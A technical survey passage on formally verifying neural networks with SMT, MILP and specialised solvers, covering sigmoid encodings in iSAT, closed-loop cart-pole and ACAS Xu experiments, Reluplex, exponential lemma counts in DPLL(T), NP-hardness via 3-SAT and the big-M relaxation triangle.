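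Outward rounding widens every interval slightly, and after hundreds of steps the widening can make the result useless, much as intervals grow from layer to layer in a deep network. The group therefore switched from double-precision numbers to longer ones, with 128 bits for 100 steps and 1024 bits for 500. This reduces rounding error, but it doesn't help when an interval grows because propagation ignores how two variables depend on each other.

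Scheibler and colleagues tested the complex property, which is closer to what an engineer would want to prove, for at most ten steps. They concluded that even their extended solver could handle only "rather small unrolling depths and very basic safety properties".

### How much of this was the network's fault?

Ehlers cites the cart-pole study as evidence that verification is already challenging for networks with 26 nodes. That number does not appear in the study, which only has a drawing of a network with two hidden layers. Two layers of ten neurons, four state inputs, a constant input and one output would add up to 26. Even if 26 is right, it is a poor measure of the problem's size, because most of the constraints came from the physics.

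The group did not test the network and the physics separately, so these results don't show which of them caused the timeouts. The study is still good evidence that propagation through many small constraints can fail. It provides no evidence about case splitting on ReLUs, because the network used sigmoid activations, which have no phases to split on.

A later experiment left out the physics. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, trained a cart-pole controller with three hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and gave its big-M encoding to Gurobi. One query was whether the network always clearly prefers to push right when the pole leans right by four to five degrees and the cart is near the centre. Gurobi solved all four such queries quickly. The experiment also used a different solver and activation function, so it does not show which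 change made the difference. But it shows that a cart-pole controller is not necessarily difficult to check for a single step.

### Three ways to encode a sigmoid in iSAT

Hiding a whole calculation from the solver saves a lot of time, so hiding a single sigmoid might also help. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj et al., 2022) tested this on networks outside a closed loop. Its compositional encoding builds the sigmoid from operations that iSAT already supports, as $1 = y\,(1 + e^{-x})$. Its dedicated propagator handles the sigmoid as one operation. Because the sigmoid always rises, the propagator only has to apply $\sigma$ to the end points of the interval for $x$, and the inverse of $\sigma$ to the end points of the interval for $y$. A third encoding encloses the curve in boxes of width 0.5, as in the early work with linear solvers.

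The group trained 16 networks, with 24 to 500 hidden neurons, to decide whether a train should brake for another train ahead. They checked each network in four scenarios, with a limit of four hours per run.

| Encoding | Runs finished (of 64) | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated propagator | 36 | 4.87 days |
| Compositional | 32 | 5.74 days |
| Boxes | 26 | 7.14 days |

The boxes did worst overall, although they were much faster on a few runs. Grundt and colleagues suspect that the many cases make the Boolean part of the search harder, but they did not test this. The boxes add case splits and lose accuracy for a solver that can propagate through the curve directly.

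On a harder property, that a train always brakes once it is inside the safety distance, the dedicated propagator finished 8 of 16 runs and the compositional encoding 4. The advantage disappeared on networks with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons that recognise handwritten digits, where the dedicated propagator proved 119 of 360 queries and the compositional encoding 118.

These gains are small compared with those in the cart-pole study. One likely reason is that $x$ appears only once in the formula for a sigmoid, so propagating through its parts gives the same interval as treating it as a single operation, apart from rounding. The dedicated propagator saves a few calls per neuron, but the solver still has to handle every neuron and every sum, which it did not have to do with the functions from 2015.

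Grundt and colleagues noticed that iSAT spent a long time preparing formulas with many terms, because it built each sum as a long chain of additions. They changed it to build a balanced tree, in which a sum of 1,024 terms is ten additions deep instead of about a thousand. This reduced the preparation time and also the solving time, though they could not fully explain the second reduction. In their test, the solving time still grew exponentially with the number of terms, but much more slowly. Moradkhani (2024) continued the work on iSAT in a doctoral thesis, *Verification of Neural Networks Containing Non-Linear Activation Functions*.

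### Other closed-loop checks

One way to avoid unrolling is to look for a barrier certificate, a function $B$ of the system's state that is at most 0 in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and decreasing over time wherever it equals 0. For the system to become unsafe, $B$ would have to rise through 0, which is impossible because it is always decreasing there. The proof therefore covers unlimited time, and each query contains the network only once.

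In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018), Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues used this method on a simulated car that follows a straight path. They obtained a candidate for $B$ from simulations and a linear program, then used dReal, another SMT solver based on interval constraint propagation, to search for states that violate the conditions. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, the whole procedure took an average of 55 seconds with 10 neurons, 746 seconds with 300 and 153 seconds with 1,000.

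Interval constraint propagation can therefore handle a thousand saturating neurons. The car's state has only two variables, its distance from the path and its angle to it. dReal can probably settle most queries by splitting these two intervals and calculating forwards through the network, which takes little computation even if the network is wide. In an unrolled problem, by contrast, errors pass from one copy to the next. However, the method requires someone to find a suitable $B$, and if the search fails, the system may still be safe. Scheibler and colleagues had suggested a related approach, Lyapunov's stability theory, and *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) later applied it to several systems, including the cart-pole.

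For the closed loop, *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) replaced general-purpose solvers with Flow\*, a tool that encloses all the states a system can reach as time passes. The sigmoid satisfies the differential equation $\sigma' = \sigma(1 - \sigma)$, so the network could be described in the same form as the physics and both passed to Flow\*. The paper chose Flow\* over Z3, which it says does not scale well on non-linear arithmetic, and over dReach, a reachability tool that scaled worse in its examples. The method was tested on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to gain momentum on one hill to climb another. For a network with two hidden layers of 16 sigmoids, Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting positions into 13 intervals and verified 12 of them, over roughly 100 steps each. Each interval took between 8 and 24 minutes.

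Ivanov and colleagues also compared their method with Gurobi on networks alone, using a piecewise-linear approximation of the sigmoid. Gurobi was faster on small networks and on networks with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while their method's grew linearly.

A MILP solver can handle the closed loop exactly only if the environment is also piecewise linear. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) combined ReLU controllers with models of their environments and translated questions about one or more steps into MILP. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Policies for Nonlinear Systems* (2021) groups this work with approaches that either assume piecewise-linear physics or fit an approximation to data. Such an approximation may not cover everything the real system can do, so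 a proof about the model may not hold for the system.

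## How did SMT and MILP solvers do on ReLU networks of 300 neurons?

In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested four SMT solvers and one MILP solver on the same ReLU networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs, fifteen times as many hidden neurons as the largest networks Pulina and Tacchella tried five years earlier. Everything in the networks and queries is linear except the ReLUs.

### The aircraft networks

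The networks in the first section's aircraft example belong to ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises whether and how sharply to turn away from an intruder. Its developers first stored this advice in a lookup table of over 2 GB, which raised concerns because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. They then explored replacing the table with a neural network, which they later divided into 45 smaller ones to make lookups faster. Together, these take up less than 3 MB.

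The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine chosen times and the five possible previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network is fully connected, with six hidden layers containing 300 ReLUs in total.

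*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) points out that dividing the network also made verification easier, although the developers did it for other reasons. In early experiments, Kuper and colleagues found that networks with many small layers were generally easier for their solver than networks with a few large ones. The 2023 comparison by Guidotti and colleagues suggests the opposite, but neither group tested enough networks to settle the matter.

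### Eight queries, six solvers

Katz and colleagues picked two of the 45 networks arbitrarily and wrote eight queries to test whether a particular output can be at least some constant $c$. The answer is always yes. The SMT solvers received the if-then-else encoding, and Gurobi received a big-M encoding. The sixth solver was their own, Reluplex. Each run had a four-hour limit. Times are in seconds, and a dash marks a timeout.

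| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yices | 1 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MathSAT | 2,040 | 9,780 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gurobi | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The five general-purpose solvers timed out on 33 of their 40 runs. Reluplex answered all eight queries in a total of 137 seconds, although Gurobi was faster on the three it solved.

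Yices and MathSAT solved the same two queries, and Gurobi solved those two and one more, so some queries were apparently easier even for very different algorithms. But on the first query Yices took one second and MathSAT took 34 minutes, though both read the same file and use the same basic simplex procedure. A solver can finish a satisfiable query early if it happens to choose the right phases, so differences in heuristics can change the running time enormously.

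Gurobi's logs show that it quickly solved the queries that needed no case splits, but timed out after four hours whenever it had to split. A satisfiable query needs no splits if the first relaxation happens to give every 0/1 variable a whole value, or if one of the solver's heuristics finds a genuine solution nearby. Katz and colleagues do not report whether Gurobi explored many branches quickly or a few slowly before it timed out.

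The group blamed the SMT solvers' poor performance on their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic. Exact arithmetic cannot explain Gurobi's timeouts, because Gurobi uses floating point. A later section covers how much exact arithmetic slowed the SMT solvers.

### What Reluplex did differently

Reluplex is also an SMT solver, but it treats a ReLU as a single constraint instead of a choice between two cases. It keeps two variables per neuron, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after it, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. Simplex first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints. Reluplex then picks a ReLU whose two values are inconsistent, changes one of them, and runs simplex again if the change has broken a linear constraint. It splits on a neuron only after five such repairs. For example, a query on the two-neuron network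 from the first section might require an input $x$ between 0 and 1 and an output $z$ of at least 0.5. All variables start at 0. Reluplex raises $z$ to 0.5, and since $z = h_1 - h_2$, it sets $h_1$ to 0.5 too. The neuron's value before the ReLU, $p_1$, is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which makes $x = 0.5$. All constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting.

Reluplex also computes in floating point and keeps tightening the bounds on each neuron as it searches. If the bounds show that a neuron's input cannot be negative, the neuron must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the new bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. Reluplex therefore differs from the other SMT solvers in at least three ways, and we cannot tell from the running times how much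 each difference matters.

### How hard were the queries?

Eight queries on two networks are a small sample, and satisfiable queries suit Reluplex particularly well. Its repairs work much like a local search, moving from one candidate to another and stopping at the first genuine solution. Running the network on many random inputs might even find an output that reaches $c$ without a solver, though how well this would work depends on how close $c$ is to the highest possible output. Katz and colleagues don't give the constants or input ranges for the eight queries.

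They also ran Reluplex on ten safety properties, most of which hold and so require a proof. The times and splits below are averages per network.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1500 | 41 | holds | 2.7 hours | 37,100 |
| | 4 | timeout | | |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | holds | 8 minutes | 88,400 |
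| | 35 | violated | 39 minutes | 8,100 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 11 minutes | 1,240 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 5 minutes | 570 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5.4 hours | 58,900 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 50 hours | 548,000 |
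| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours | 117,000 |
| 9. Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | holds | 28 hours | 227,000 |
| 10. Intruder far away, after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 5.5 hours | 88,500 |

Reluplex needed more than five hours for five of the last six properties and timed out on the other. These times are not directly comparable with the four-hour limit in the solver comparison, because one property may take several queries, for example one for each competing advisory. Still, they are far longer than the 2 to 93 seconds Reluplex took on the eight test queries. Katz and colleagues report no runs of the other solvers on the ten properties. Their comparison therefore shows that general-purpose solvers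 failed on queries that Reluplex solved quickly, but not how large the gap is on harder ones.

Reluplex also takes longer when the input range is wider. Around one test point, it took 6 seconds to prove that changing the inputs by up to 0.01 could not alter the advisory, and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. MathSAT slowed down similarly in the 2023 experiments. The input ranges of the eight queries are unknown, so the timeouts cannot be attributed to network size alone.

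Reluplex's own developers ran the test, which could have biased the results. They chose its threshold of five repairs because it worked well in their experiments, and they don't mention tuning the other solvers. But simple favouritism is an unlikely explanation, because one of them, Barrett, was also a lead developer of CVC4, which solved none of the problems.

### The encoding that Gurobi received

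Gurobi's results depend on the constant $M$, which Katz and colleagues describe only as "very large" and say can be regarded as infinite. The appendix to their paper gives the encoding of a single ReLU, with no value for $M$ and no finite bounds on hidden neurons. Gurobi may have computed some bounds, since MILP solvers usually try to tighten bounds before branching. It is unclear from the paper whether the input files contained any.

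The encoding has another weakness. A ReLU's output is never smaller than its input, so $y \ge x$ holds in both phases, and the big-M encoding in the first section includes it as a constraint of its own. Katz and colleagues used two 0/1 variables, $b_{\text{on}}$ and $b_{\text{off}}$, and wrote

$$x - y \le M\,b_{\text{off}},$$

which enforces $y \ge x$ only if the neuron is active. With whole values this makes no difference, because the other constraints force $x \le 0$ and $y = 0$ when the neuron is inactive. In the relaxation, however, it does make a difference. For $x = 1$ and $M = 10$, as in the first section, the relaxation of the earlier encoding allows any output from 1 to 5.5, and this one allows any output from 0 to 5.5. If $M$ is a million, the upper limit rises to about 500,000.

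Such a large $M$ can also produce false solutions. MILP solvers accept a value as an integer if it is within a small tolerance of one, often $10^{-5}$. With $M = 10^6$, a neuron with $b_{\text{on}} = 10^{-5}$ counts as inactive, yet the constraint $y \le M b_{\text{on}}$ lets it output up to 10. Gurobi was right that the three queries it answered are satisfiable, but it may have answered them quickly because the encoding allowed false solutions. Katz and colleagues do not say whether they ran its solutions through the networks.

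Kuper and colleagues, who include four of the five people behind Reluplex, concluded that researchers should build specialised solvers for networks instead of treating existing ones as black boxes. Reluplex's results support building specialised solvers, but they are weaker evidence against the existing ones, because each of those was given only one encoding, and Gurobi's was poor. Ehlers, whose experiments a later section covers, gave similar solvers better bounds.

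### Avoiding the splits

In 2016, two groups applied general-purpose solvers to larger networks by giving up part of the guarantee. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) used Z3, one of the two solvers that later failed on all eight ACAS Xu queries. Its tool searches for misclassified images near a given image. It moves through the surrounding region in small steps and checks the network's classification at each step, so it only has to check a finite number of points.

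That number can still be enormous. If each of the 784 pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit can go up by one, down by one or stay the same, there are $3^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{374}$. The tool therefore changes only a limited number of values, preferably those furthest from the average of their layer. It also divides them into groups that it assumes are independent, so it can search each group separately.

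Huang and colleagues analysed the network one layer at a time, using Z3 to find steps in each layer that match the steps in the layer before. According to the blog post *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”*, this approach made the problem tractable for an SMT solver. The post also questions the method's assumption that a human would give every point in the region the same label, because nobody can look at the values in a hidden layer and judge what label they should have.

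The method proves safety only if the classification cannot change and change back within a single step. This is easy to ensure in the input layer for real images, because pixels take whole values from 0 to 255 and a step of one unit skips nothing. Hidden layers have no such unit. When Huang and colleagues calculated their step sizes exactly, the steps were often so small that checking them all took too long, and the team settled for an approximate match between layers. Katz and colleagues objected that a misclassified input could lie between the points checked.

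Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues removed the phase choices in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016). They ran the network on an image and required every ReLU to stay in the phase it had for that image. This leaves a single linear program, whose solution is the closest image with these phases that the network assigns to the original image's second most likely class.

The restriction can make the search miss violations. In the two-neuron network, starting from $x = 0.5$ makes $h_1$ active and $h_2$ inactive, which limits the search to $x \ge 0$. The output is never negative there, so the linear program cannot find $x = -0.5$, which gives an output of −0.5. The method still worked well as an attack. On LeNet, a network that recognises handwritten digits, it found a misclassified image within 20 brightness levels (out of 255) of the original for 7.15% of the test images,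 compared with 1.32% for an earlier attack algorithm.

Each search took about 1.5 seconds on LeNet and 10 to 15 seconds on a 23-layer network for small colour photographs. Bastani and colleagues got this speed partly by starting with only the equations and adding an inequality when a solution violated it. Without this technique, a search on LeNet took more than two minutes. The 23-layer network is much larger than any ACAS Xu network, so a linear programming solver can handle a large network's equations quickly when the phase of every ReLU is fixed.

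## Why does each ReLU multiply the cases an SMT solver must check?

In the worst case, an SMT solver must rule out every combination of phases before it can return "unsatisfiable". A single layer of unconnected neurons is enough to cause this.

### Three neurons, eight lemmas

Take $n$ inputs, each between −1 and 1, and pass each one through its own ReLU, so that $y_i = \max(0, x_i)$. The query is whether the outputs can add up to $n + 0.5$ or more. They cannot, because no output exceeds 1. For $n = 3$, the required total is

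$$y_1 + y_2 + y_3 \ge 3.5.$$

Before the SAT solver chooses any phase, the theory solver has the input limits and the required total, but no constraint connecting $y_i$ to $x_i$, so simplex can reach the total by setting $y_1$ to 3.5. If the SAT solver then makes the first neuron active, the constraint $y_1 = x_1$ limits $y_1$ to 1, and simplex raises $y_2$ instead. If the second neuron becomes active too, simplex raises $y_3$. The total has no upper limit until the third neuron also has a phase. With all three active, the total is at most 3, and the theory solver returns its first lemma, which forbids this combination. It rules out the other seven combinations in the same way.

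| Lemma | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Highest total | What the SAT solver can now conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | active | active | active | 3 | |
| 2 | active | active | inactive | 2 | 1 and 2 are not both active |
| 3 | active | inactive | active | 2 | |
| 4 | active | inactive | inactive | 1 | 1 is inactive |
| 5 | inactive | active | active | 2 | |
| 6 | inactive | active | inactive | 1 | 2 is inactive |
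| 7 | inactive | inactive | active | 1 | |
| 8 | inactive | inactive | inactive | 0 | no combination is left |

In the last row, the total falls short by 3.5, yet the lemma still needs all three phases. Without the third neuron's phase, $y_3$ would have no upper limit and could make up the 3.5 by itself. Every lemma therefore contains the phases of all $n$ neurons and excludes exactly one combination, so the solver needs $2^n$ lemmas. That is 8 for three neurons and 1,048,576 for twenty. At 10,000 lemmas per second, twenty neurons would take under two minutes, thirty would take 30 hours and forty would take three and a half years.

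Choosing the phases in a cleverer order does not help. *A Concurrency Problem with Exponential DPLL(T) Proofs* (Hadarean, Horn and King, 2015) proves this through a lower bound on the number of theory lemmas in any proof that uses only the constraints already in the formula. It calls an assignment of truth values critical if it satisfies the Boolean part of the formula and contains exactly one minimal conflict, a set of incompatible constraints from which nothing can be removed. If no critical assignment in a collection contains the conflict of another, every proof needs at least one lemma per assignment. A lemma that excluded two of them would have to contain both conflicts, so each assignment would contain the other's conflict.

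In the ReLU example, each combination of phases gives one such assignment. If neuron $i$ is active, $y_i = x_i$ is true and $y_i = 0$ is false; if it is inactive, the reverse holds. Each assignment's conflict contains the true equation for every neuron. Any other combination makes at least one of those equations false, so it does not contain the same conflict. The theorem therefore gives a minimum of $2^n$ for every branching heuristic and restart strategy.

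### The one constraint that is missing

A person solves the example by noticing that $y_i \le 1$ holds in both phases. If the formula includes this bound as an extra constraint for every neuron, simplex finds the contradiction before the SAT solver makes any choices, because the outputs add up to at most $n$ and the query requires $n + 0.5$.

The solver benefits even if the formula mentions $y_i \le 1$ without asserting it. It then needs two lemmas per neuron, one stating that $y_i = x_i$ and $x_i \le 1$ imply $y_i \le 1$, and the other that $y_i = 0$ implies $y_i \le 1$. Since every neuron is in one of these two phases, the SAT solver concludes that $y_i \le 1$ always holds. A final lemma states that the required total is incompatible with these limits. That makes $2n + 1$ lemmas, or 41 for twenty neurons instead of over a million.

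Real solvers may derive this constraint when they simplify the formula before searching, since it is easy to calculate that an if-then-else that returns either $x_i$ or 0 cannot exceed 1 when $x_i \le 1$. The example therefore shows a limit of the core procedure, but it can't be used to predict how long Z3 or MathSAT would take on this file. The limit also does not apply to every solver for networks. Reluplex tightens bounds as it searches, so it can apply the upper bound on $x_i$ to $y_i$ without a case split. A MILP solver can also avoid splits here if its constant $M$ is small enough.

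### An old problem in SMT

SMT researchers knew about this weakness before anyone applied their solvers to ReLU networks. They call formulas that expose it diamond formulas, because a diagram of a program that splits into two branches and rejoins looks like a diamond. A chain of $n$ diamonds has $2^n$ paths.

*How to Compute Worst-Case Execution Time by Optimization Modulo Theory* (2014) used SMT solvers to find the longest time a program can take. In one example, the program has $n$ fragments, each with two consecutive if-statements that test the same condition. If the condition is true, the first statement takes 2 units of time and the second takes 3; if it is false, they take 3 and 2. Each fragment takes 5 units either way, so the program takes exactly $5n$ units. On the formula for this program, the running time of every leading solver tested grew exponentially with $n$. The paper addressed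 this by adding constraints such as $t_i + u_i \le 5$ to the formula, where $t_i$ and $u_i$ are the times of the two statements. These constraints play the same role as $y_i \le 1$ in the ReLU example.

Hadarean and colleagues applied their theorem to a program in which $N$ threads each read a shared number and write back that number plus one. The number starts at 0, and the solver has to prove that it never exceeds $N$. Here too, each part contributes at most 1 and the query requires a total above the number of parts. The minimum number of lemmas grows factorially, even faster than in the ReLU example, and experiments with several solvers confirmed this growth. They proved the same lower bound for two encodings, whose sizes grow with the cube and the square of the number of memory accesses, so a smaller formula does not guarantee a shorter proof.

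Bjørner, de Moura and Dutertre looked for a way to let a solver discover the missing constraints itself. *Accelerating lemma learning using joins* points out that most SMT solvers use only the constraints in the given formula, and so take exponential time on diamonds. A calculus that can freely create new constraints solves diamonds in polynomial time, but was very slow in practice. They therefore proposed a more limited operation, called a join. The solver tries both sides of a case split, collects simple consequences on each side, such as bounds on single variables, and keeps whatever holds on both. If one side gives $x > 5$ and the other gives $x > 4$, the solver keeps $x > 4$, which holds in either case.

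For a ReLU, the active phase gives $y_i \le 1$ and the inactive phase gives $y_i \le 0$, so $y_i \le 1$ holds in either phase. The solver tries both phases of each neuron, one neuron at a time. Twenty neurons take 40 short trials, after which simplex can refute the query.

Joins require the solver to look for the right kind of constraint. Bjørner and colleagues suggest bounds, equalities between two variables, and limits on the difference between two variables. Bounds are enough for the ReLU example. In the timing example, the useful constraint limits the sum of two variables, and bounding each variable separately by 3 only limits the sum to 6 per fragment, which is too weak. Networks contain many such dependencies between neurons. Z3 and Yices can add constraints that the formula does not contain, so the lower bound of $2^n$ does not strictly apply to them. But this only helps if the added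 constraints are useful, and Z3 still solved none of the eight ACAS Xu queries.

### Why clause learning helps less than usual

SAT solvers also face $2^n$ combinations of truth values, but they routinely solve formulas with many thousands of variables. One main reason is that they learn a clause from every conflict. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Monniaux, 2016) explains that the solver can reuse such a clause in many parts of the search. For some formulas, proofs that reuse clauses can be exponentially shorter than any proof that doesn't.

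Shorter lemmas exclude more combinations. A lemma that contains the phases of $k$ out of $n$ neurons excludes $2^{n-k}$ combinations, because the remaining $n - k$ neurons can have any phase. Suppose the query is only whether $y_1$ can reach 1.5. The solver then needs two lemmas, one for each phase of the first neuron, and each excludes half of all combinations. With twenty neurons, one such lemma excludes as many combinations as 524,288 lemmas from the original query. Each of those original lemmas excludes only a combination that the solver has already tried and would not try again, so it doesn't shorten the rest of the search.

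A clause in a typical SAT problem connects only a few variables, so a conflict often has a short explanation. But in a fully connected network, each neuron's input is a weighted sum of the outputs of every neuron in the previous layer. To show that this sum is too small, the theory solver needs an upper bound on every term, and in the plain encoding it can get each bound only from the phase of the neuron that produces the term.

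Extra constraints can shorten the lemmas even if they give no upper limit. Suppose the query concerns ten neurons with a weight of 1 and ten with a weight of −1:

$$y_1 + \dots + y_{10} - y_{11} - \dots - y_{20} \ge 10.5.$$

In the if-then-else encoding, an undecided $y_{11}$ can be any number, even a large negative one, so each lemma must include all twenty phases. If the formula also contains $y_i \ge 0$ for every neuron, the last ten outputs can only lower the total, so the lemmas can leave out their phases, and the number of lemmas falls from $2^{20}$ to $2^{10} = 1024$. The big-M encoding always contains $y \ge 0$, but the if-then-else encoding that Katz and colleagues gave to the SMT solvers does not, so those solvers had to derive it.

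### What layers add

In the example, every neuron has an input of its own, so all $2^n$ combinations of phases can occur. Real networks often have far fewer inputs than neurons. Each neuron in the first hidden layer changes phase along a flat boundary in the space of inputs. In a space of $d$ dimensions, $n$ such boundaries create at most

$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$$

regions. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and, if its 300 ReLUs are spread evenly over six layers, 50 neurons in the first one. At most 2,369,936 of the $2^{50}$ combinations for that layer can occur, or about one in 475 million.

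Clause learning works well on the combinations of phases that cannot occur, because a single lemma can exclude a large share of all combinations. By Helly's theorem, any set of linear inequalities in five variables with no common solution includes six or fewer that already conflict. A lemma that excludes an impossible combination in the first layer therefore contains at most six phases, so it excludes at least one in 64 of all combinations.

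This advantage disappears when a conflict involves the next layer. Let the $n$ neurons from the example feed a neuron

$$z = \max(0,\; y_1 + \dots + y_n - n - 0.5).$$

The neuron with output $z$ never becomes active, because its input is at most −0.5. If a query asks whether $z$ can reach 0.1, one lemma rules out the inactive phase. To rule out the active phase, the solver has to prove that the outputs feeding the neuron cannot add up to $n + 0.5$. This is the original problem, so the solver needs $2^n$ lemmas to settle the phase of one neuron. Other neurons in the same layer sum the same outputs with different weights, so the solver may have to repeat much of this work for each of them.

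Lemmas also grow longer with depth. A lemma for a conflict over an output score must include the phase of every neuron in the last hidden layer that has a non-zero weight to that score. An active neuron outputs a sum over the previous layer, so the lemma usually needs that layer's phases too, and so on back to the inputs. An inactive neuron outputs 0 whatever its inputs, so it adds no phases from earlier layers. But one active neuron per layer is enough to bring in all the phases of the layer before, and in an ACAS Xu network a lemma can contain up to 300 phases.

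However, once the SAT solver has chosen all the phases in one layer, the inputs to the next layer are linear functions of the network's inputs. If the allowed range of inputs is narrow, many of these functions cannot change sign within it, so the theory solver can work out the phases of those neurons from constraints already in the formula, without a case split. This is possible from the start in the first hidden layer. Avoiding these splits probably explains why MathSAT was so much faster on narrow input ranges in the 2023 tests.

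Depth can make the search longer or shorter. Sums in a narrow layer have fewer terms. This may be one reason Kuper and colleagues had less trouble with many narrow layers than with a few wide ones, although Reluplex treats undecided neurons differently.

### Is the problem simply too hard for any solver?

Katz and colleagues proved that network verification is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose "satisfiable" answers can be checked quickly. A list of phases is enough to check such an answer for a network query, because once the phases are fixed, a linear program can find a violating input in polynomial time. An "unsatisfiable" answer proves the property, but no comparably short evidence for it is known to exist in every case.

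A translation from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, shows why network queries are at least as hard. A 3-SAT problem lists clauses such as "$b_1$ or not $b_2$ or $b_3$", and the task is to find true/false values that satisfy all of them. To turn $m$ variables and $k$ clauses into a network, give it one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable. Two ReLUs per variable compute

$$t_i = \max(0,\, 2x_i - 1) + \max(0,\, 1 - 2x_i),$$

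which equals 1 at $x_i = 0$ and $x_i = 1$ and is smaller everywhere in between. One more ReLU represents each clause. For the clause above, it computes

$$c = 1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\big).$$

When each input is 0 or 1, $c$ is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For example, $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, $x_3 = 0$ makes all three parts of the clause false, so $c = 1 - \max(0, 1) = 0$.

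The query requires the $t_i$ to add up to at least $m$ and the values $c$ to add up to at least $k$. None of these values can exceed 1, so each must equal 1. Every input is then 0 or 1, and every clause is true. The query is satisfiable exactly when the 3-SAT formula is, so deciding such queries is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 600 ReLUs in that layer.

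If NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists assume, the result guarantees that some networks are hard, but it does not show that trained networks are among them. On other problems that are just as hard in the worst case, SAT and SMT solvers easily handle instances with millions of variables and clauses. Kremer, Ábrahám and Ganesh (2021) call this contrast surprising in *On the proof complexity of MCSAT*.

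NP-completeness also applies equally to every solver, so it cannot explain why Reluplex succeeded on the ACAS Xu queries where CVC4 and Z3 failed. The $n$-ReLU example shows even more clearly that the difficulty can come from the method rather than the problem. A person can solve it with one line of arithmetic, but DPLL(T) needs $2^n$ lemmas unless it adds constraints.

There is less evidence that this mechanism caused the timeouts on real networks. Katz and colleagues write that they and others have seen the $2^n$ behaviour in practice, and Kuper and colleagues also blame the disjunction that each ReLU adds. Neither group supports this with a count of lemmas or case splits. Some networks also require checking fewer than $2^n$ cases, as MathSAT's success with 64 neurons shows.

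The eight ACAS Xu queries were also satisfiable, whereas the lower bound concerns proofs that no solution exists. A solver can still run into that bound on a satisfiable query, because if an early choice of phases excludes every solution, the solver must refute all the remaining cases under that choice before reversing it. Suppose a query is satisfiable if either the twenty outputs in the example reach 20.5 or some other neuron reaches 0.5. A solver that tries the second option first can finish immediately, but one that starts with the first may need a million lemmas before it tries the second. This could be why Yices was so much faster than MathSAT on the first ACAS Xu query.

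## Why do loose bounds make a MILP solver branch so often?

In the $n$-ReLU example from the previous section, a basic SMT solver has no upper limit on a neuron's output until it has chosen the neuron's phase. A MILP solver has one from the start because its relaxation includes every neuron. But this limit depends on the bounds in the encoding, and loose bounds can make it so high that the solver still has to split on every neuron.

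### The triangle

Suppose a neuron's input $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$, where $l$ is negative and $u$ is positive. In the relaxation, $a$ can take any value from 0 to 1, and the big-M constraints are

$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge x,\qquad y \le u\,a,\qquad y \le x - l(1-a).$$

To see which pairs of $x$ and $y$ they allow, one can eliminate $a$. The third constraint requires $a \ge y/u$. The fourth requires $a \le 1 - (y-x)/(-l)$. A suitable $a$ exists if the first limit is no higher than the second:

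$$\frac{y}{u} \le 1 - \frac{y-x}{-l}.$$

Multiplying both sides by the positive number $-ul$ and collecting the terms in $y$ gives

$$y \le \frac{u(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

Together with $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$, this describes a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. Ehlers used these three constraints in 2017, and *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) calls them the Planet relaxation, after his solver. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU between $l$ and $u$, so no linear constraints on $x$ and $y$ alone can tighten it.

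Inside the triangle, a neuron with a negative input can still have a positive output. With bounds of −1 and 1, an input of −0.5 allows any output up to 0.25. The error is largest at $x = 0$, where the real output is 0 and the relaxation allows up to $-ul/(u-l)$:

| $l$ | $u$ | Highest relaxed output at $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −10 | 10 | 5 |
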